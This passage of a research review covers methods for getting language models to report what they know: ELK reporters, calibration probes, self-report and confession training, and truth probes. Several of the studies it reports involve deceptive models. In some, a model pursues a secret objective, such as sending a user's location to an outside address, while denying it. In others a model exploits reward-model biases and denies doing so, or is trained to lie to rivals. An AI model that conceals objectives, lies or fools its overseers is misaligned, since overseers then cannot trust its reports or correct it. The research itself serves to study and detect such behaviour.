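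human simulator: answer = H(a, v)

The translator describes what the state represents about the vault. The simulator predicts what a person who saw the actions and the video would conclude. When people can check the scene, their conclusion is true, so the two reporters give the same answer and have the same training loss. They disagree when the system tampers with the camera in a way people can't detect. The translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

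Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the system has already interpreted the scene, and they don't claim that training will produce the simulator. But the training data don't favour the translator, and mistakes in the data favour the simulator because it reproduces them.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Confidence is easier to study than hidden facts about a vault, because researchers can check how often a model's answers are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Predictions from models trained on trivia also helped identify which arithmetic, story-completion and programming questions those models could answer, but the probabilities were poorly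 calibrated on these tasks.

A model could predict whether it will answer a question correctly by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models with similar ability but different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found less evidence that a model has special knowledge of whether its own answers are right. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to train a LoRA adapter that judged correctness better than prompting did. A classifier on the unchanged hidden states did worse, especially on open-ended questions. But Mistral 7B learned to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B judged its own. In another test, the researchers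 kept the correctness labels but replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong ones. The resulting model still did about as well as the classifier on hidden states, so the question alone is a useful predictor of whether an answer will be right. A model can therefore state well-calibrated confidence by making a forecast that any informed observer could make.

The newest comparable result uses a probe to supply the training labels. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

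calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 40 right, its error is 0.5. The error doesn't measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence has an error of 0, but its AUC is 0.5.

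Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state between its written reasoning and its answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. The researchers then sampled 20 responses per training question and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score. In one response, the model wrongly named York instead of Glasgow as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. They replaced the 85 with the probe's score of 66. A second model filtered out responses whose wording clashed with the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited responses so that it would state such scores without a probe.

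| Source of the stated confidence | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, three other datasets | AUC, three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original numbers, rescaled to fit TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Training on each question's observed accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Training on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Training on probe scores averaged by question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

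Rescaling the original numbers, like moving the threshold for YES in the logic task, worked well only on the kind of data used to fit it. Observed accuracy was a closer estimate than the probe's score of how often the model got a training question right, but it made a worse training label. Xi and colleagues think that the model can learn the probe's ranking of questions because its hidden states encode that ranking. Observed accuracy also varies in ways the hidden states don't encode, so the model can only memorize those variations, which doesn't help on new questions. In support of this, labels with the probe's ranking and observed accuracy's values reduced the error on the other datasets to 0.145, while labels with observed accuracy's ranking and the probe's values left it at 0.233.

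Training a model's final confidence directly on whether its answers are correct, instead of on probe scores, also works. ConfTuner, which does this, reached an error of 0.125 and a higher AUC of 0.815 on the same datasets. But its confidences were less consistent. When a response also gave a confidence within its reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

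Other studies also find that models' internal signals are better calibrated than the confidence they state. In a model that forecasts events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for stated probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and attributes this to a failure of readout. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model's stated confidence towards its internal signal.

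None of these methods can teach a model to report doubt it doesn't have. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the other measures of confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. The probe was also much better at identifying questions the model could answer than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question (AUC 0.650). Training on its scores therefore mostly teaches the model to report which questions it tends to get right.

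### Training a model to admit things

A model may also conceal information that it can use. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors, then tested whether it would admit to hidden objectives. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, used 385 school-level questions, each paired once with a correct answer and once with a false one, making 770 examples. After each answer came a follow-up question about whether it was true, which the model learned to answer honestly. Because the training covered both the first answer and the follow-up reply, the model also learned to give false answers some of the time.

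The test tasks ran for 20 to 150 turns. The model's instructions included a secret objective, such as sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and told it not to reveal this. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true:

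F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having an objective and scored 0. After fine-tuning, the model scored 0.98, and further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

This is a large change in behaviour, but the original model could already use the information. It pursued the objective given in its prompt while denying that the objective existed. The trained model may also have become less obedient in general. When system and user instructions conflicted, it followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the secret was a system instruction too, but Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience was the main cause of the change.

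The trained model could also make these admissions without access to the hidden states that had guided the actions. The researchers gave it transcripts of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out and questioned it as if it had done them itself. The trained model detected hidden objectives only slightly less well, though it recovered fewer details.

Two variations show more about what the training taught. When the researchers supplied the false answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions, questioning it recovered no details on any task. They also tried very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to correctly call these answers false mostly eliminated the effect on hidden objectives, while training it to call them true restored much of the effect.

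This result complicates training honesty on checked facts. A careful human labeller would mark those answers false, and training with those labels worked badly. Any label that contradicts the model's own state penalizes a direct translator, even if the label is correct.

In OpenAI's confessions method (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), as *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model writes a confession after its main answer. The reward for an honest confession is separate from the reward for the task. The trained models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour.

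To see why the separation helps, suppose a model can earn a task reward of 1 by cheating, and an honest confession earns 0.5. If confessing forfeits the task reward, concealment earns 1 and confession earns 0.5, so training favours concealment. If confessing doesn't affect the task reward, concealment still earns 1 but confession earns 1.5, so training favours confession. Someone or something still has to judge whether the confession is honest. If the judge can't tell, a confession that matches the judge's suspicions earns as much as a true one, which is the reporter problem again.

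### Turning a learned behaviour into a report

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue an objective it learned from examples without being able to describe it. Some models do describe their learned tendencies without being trained to report them, as models trained on risky bets did. These descriptions are less reliable when the behaviour depends on a trigger.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train an adapter for this case. They start with a fine-tuned model and the data used to fine-tune it. At each of eight layers, they compute a direction, v, by taking the average hidden state at the end of up to 500 prompts from that data and subtracting the average for ordinary prompts, much as Lindsey computes concept vectors.

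The adapter learns to keep the model's hidden states partly aligned with v while the model answers general questions about its own behaviour. The penalty at each layer is

L_align = max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

where cos is the cosine similarity, after the states have been centred. The penalty disappears once the similarity reaches 0.2. On its own, it can cause a model that has learned to reply in French to do so when asked about itself, instead of describing the habit in English. A second penalty therefore keeps the states near a direction associated with describing a behaviour rather than performing it. The usual text-prediction loss keeps the answers coherent.

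The researchers tested the method on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a hit if at least one answer described the target behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviours. Answers that falsely claimed some distinctive behaviour fell from 59% of all answers to 29%. Counting one correct answer in five as a hit is generous, because an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour still has to pick out the true report. The reports identify the behaviour but not its trigger, and the model often makes one up.

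Some evidence suggests that the reports depend on what the model has learned. Training the adapter with a random direction produced no correct reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński also applied the method to a model at five points while it was learning to answer in French after a trigger. They measured learning by how much more French the model used with the trigger than without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while this score was 0.26 or lower, and rose above 0.50 once the score reached 0.70. All five versions came from the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the change.

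The adapter might still work much as an injected "bread" vector does, by making the model more likely to talk about French. Steering without the adapter didn't reproduce the effect on the one dataset where the researchers tried it, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But the adapter may have created a link between the model's behaviour and its reports that wasn't there before. In that case, an auditor could still use the reports, but they wouldn't show that the original model could examine its own behaviour.

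### A reviewer that stays off until the answer is finished

Self-report fine-tuning and confession training change weights that the model also uses for ordinary work. Split Personality Training, which Dietz and colleagues propose, leaves the main model unchanged and adds an adapter, which stays off while the model answers. A special marker then switches the adapter on, and the model reviews its answer and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

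To create the training reviews, Dietz and colleagues gave a stronger model information that a reader of the answer would lack. They showed it two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery, and told it which set had produced which answer. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the adapter could succeed by imitating that outside reviewer, which is essentially the reporter problem.

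One test of the method used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit a reward model's invented biases, for example by mentioning countries' populations where they weren't relevant. It had also been trained to deny this.

| Reviewer | Flagged answers with the habits | Passed clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
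| The same model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The comparison with ordinary Llama is more informative, because that model had never learned the habits and had to judge from the text. The adapter's advantage must therefore come largely from knowledge in the trained model. That knowledge could be in the weights, though, rather than in the hidden states that produced a particular answer. The reviewer might reread the answer and recognize a familiar habit, even if another model had written it. Preserving the original hidden states exactly lowered overall accuracy from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

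The method also did very badly at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case the reviewer would have no hidden knowledge to report.

### When a truth probe learns the expected answer

A probe can have the reporter problem too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model sees a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival.

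| Who asks | True value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could learn either. With a rival, they are always opposite. The same probe's two scores on rival cases must therefore add up to one:

AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

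Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every test case. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally cases had an AUC of 0.006 on rival cases. An AUC that low indicates a reversed ranking rather than missing information, so it isn't evidence that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states.

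The second probe had about twice as many training examples. It also needed labelled lies, which an auditor won't have if nobody has caught the model lying. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may only be decoding a retained copy of it. In a harder version, models had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe could still decode it perfectly from later layers of Gemma, but none of the models tested on that version lied reliably.

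The recovered direction gave little control over the answers. Steering Gemma along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Steering Qwen2.5-14B much more strongly made 56.9% of answers to rivals truthful when the true value was 1. But Jayabahu steered in the same direction in every case, so the steering might have favoured the answer 1 rather than the truth. Adding a probe's loss to training helped models compare numbers when the right answers were known, but training against a probe can change what the probe detects without making the model honest.

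### Changing the state but not the evidence

Labelled questions can't show whether a model has become a translator or a simulator, because both give the same answers to them. A better test changes the model's internal state but nothing that a person could see. In the vault example, an experimenter would edit the part of the state that represents interference with the camera. If the actions and predicted video stayed the same, only the translator's answer would change.

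However, a report can vary with a model's state without describing it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among situations that fit what people can see. So when the state is edited, the report has to change to match the edit, as the moves the Othello model predicted as legal did when experimenters flipped a disc on its internal board. The report has to match the edit even on questions that had no training labels.

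Researchers could test stated confidence by editing the signal that the probe reads, keeping the question and written reasoning unchanged, and checking whether the stated number moves accordingly. For self-report fine-tuning and confessions, they could instil an objective through training instead of writing it in the prompt, then weaken it and see whether the admissions fade too. Kutsyk and Zieliński came closest with their five versions of one model, but they trained a new adapter for each version. A stricter test would apply one fixed adapter to all five. Split Personality Training needs a test of whether its reviewer can distinguish an answer the model wrote from an identical one that someone else inserted. In a similar test, Opus 4.1 disowned a planted word unless the matching concept had been injected beforehand.
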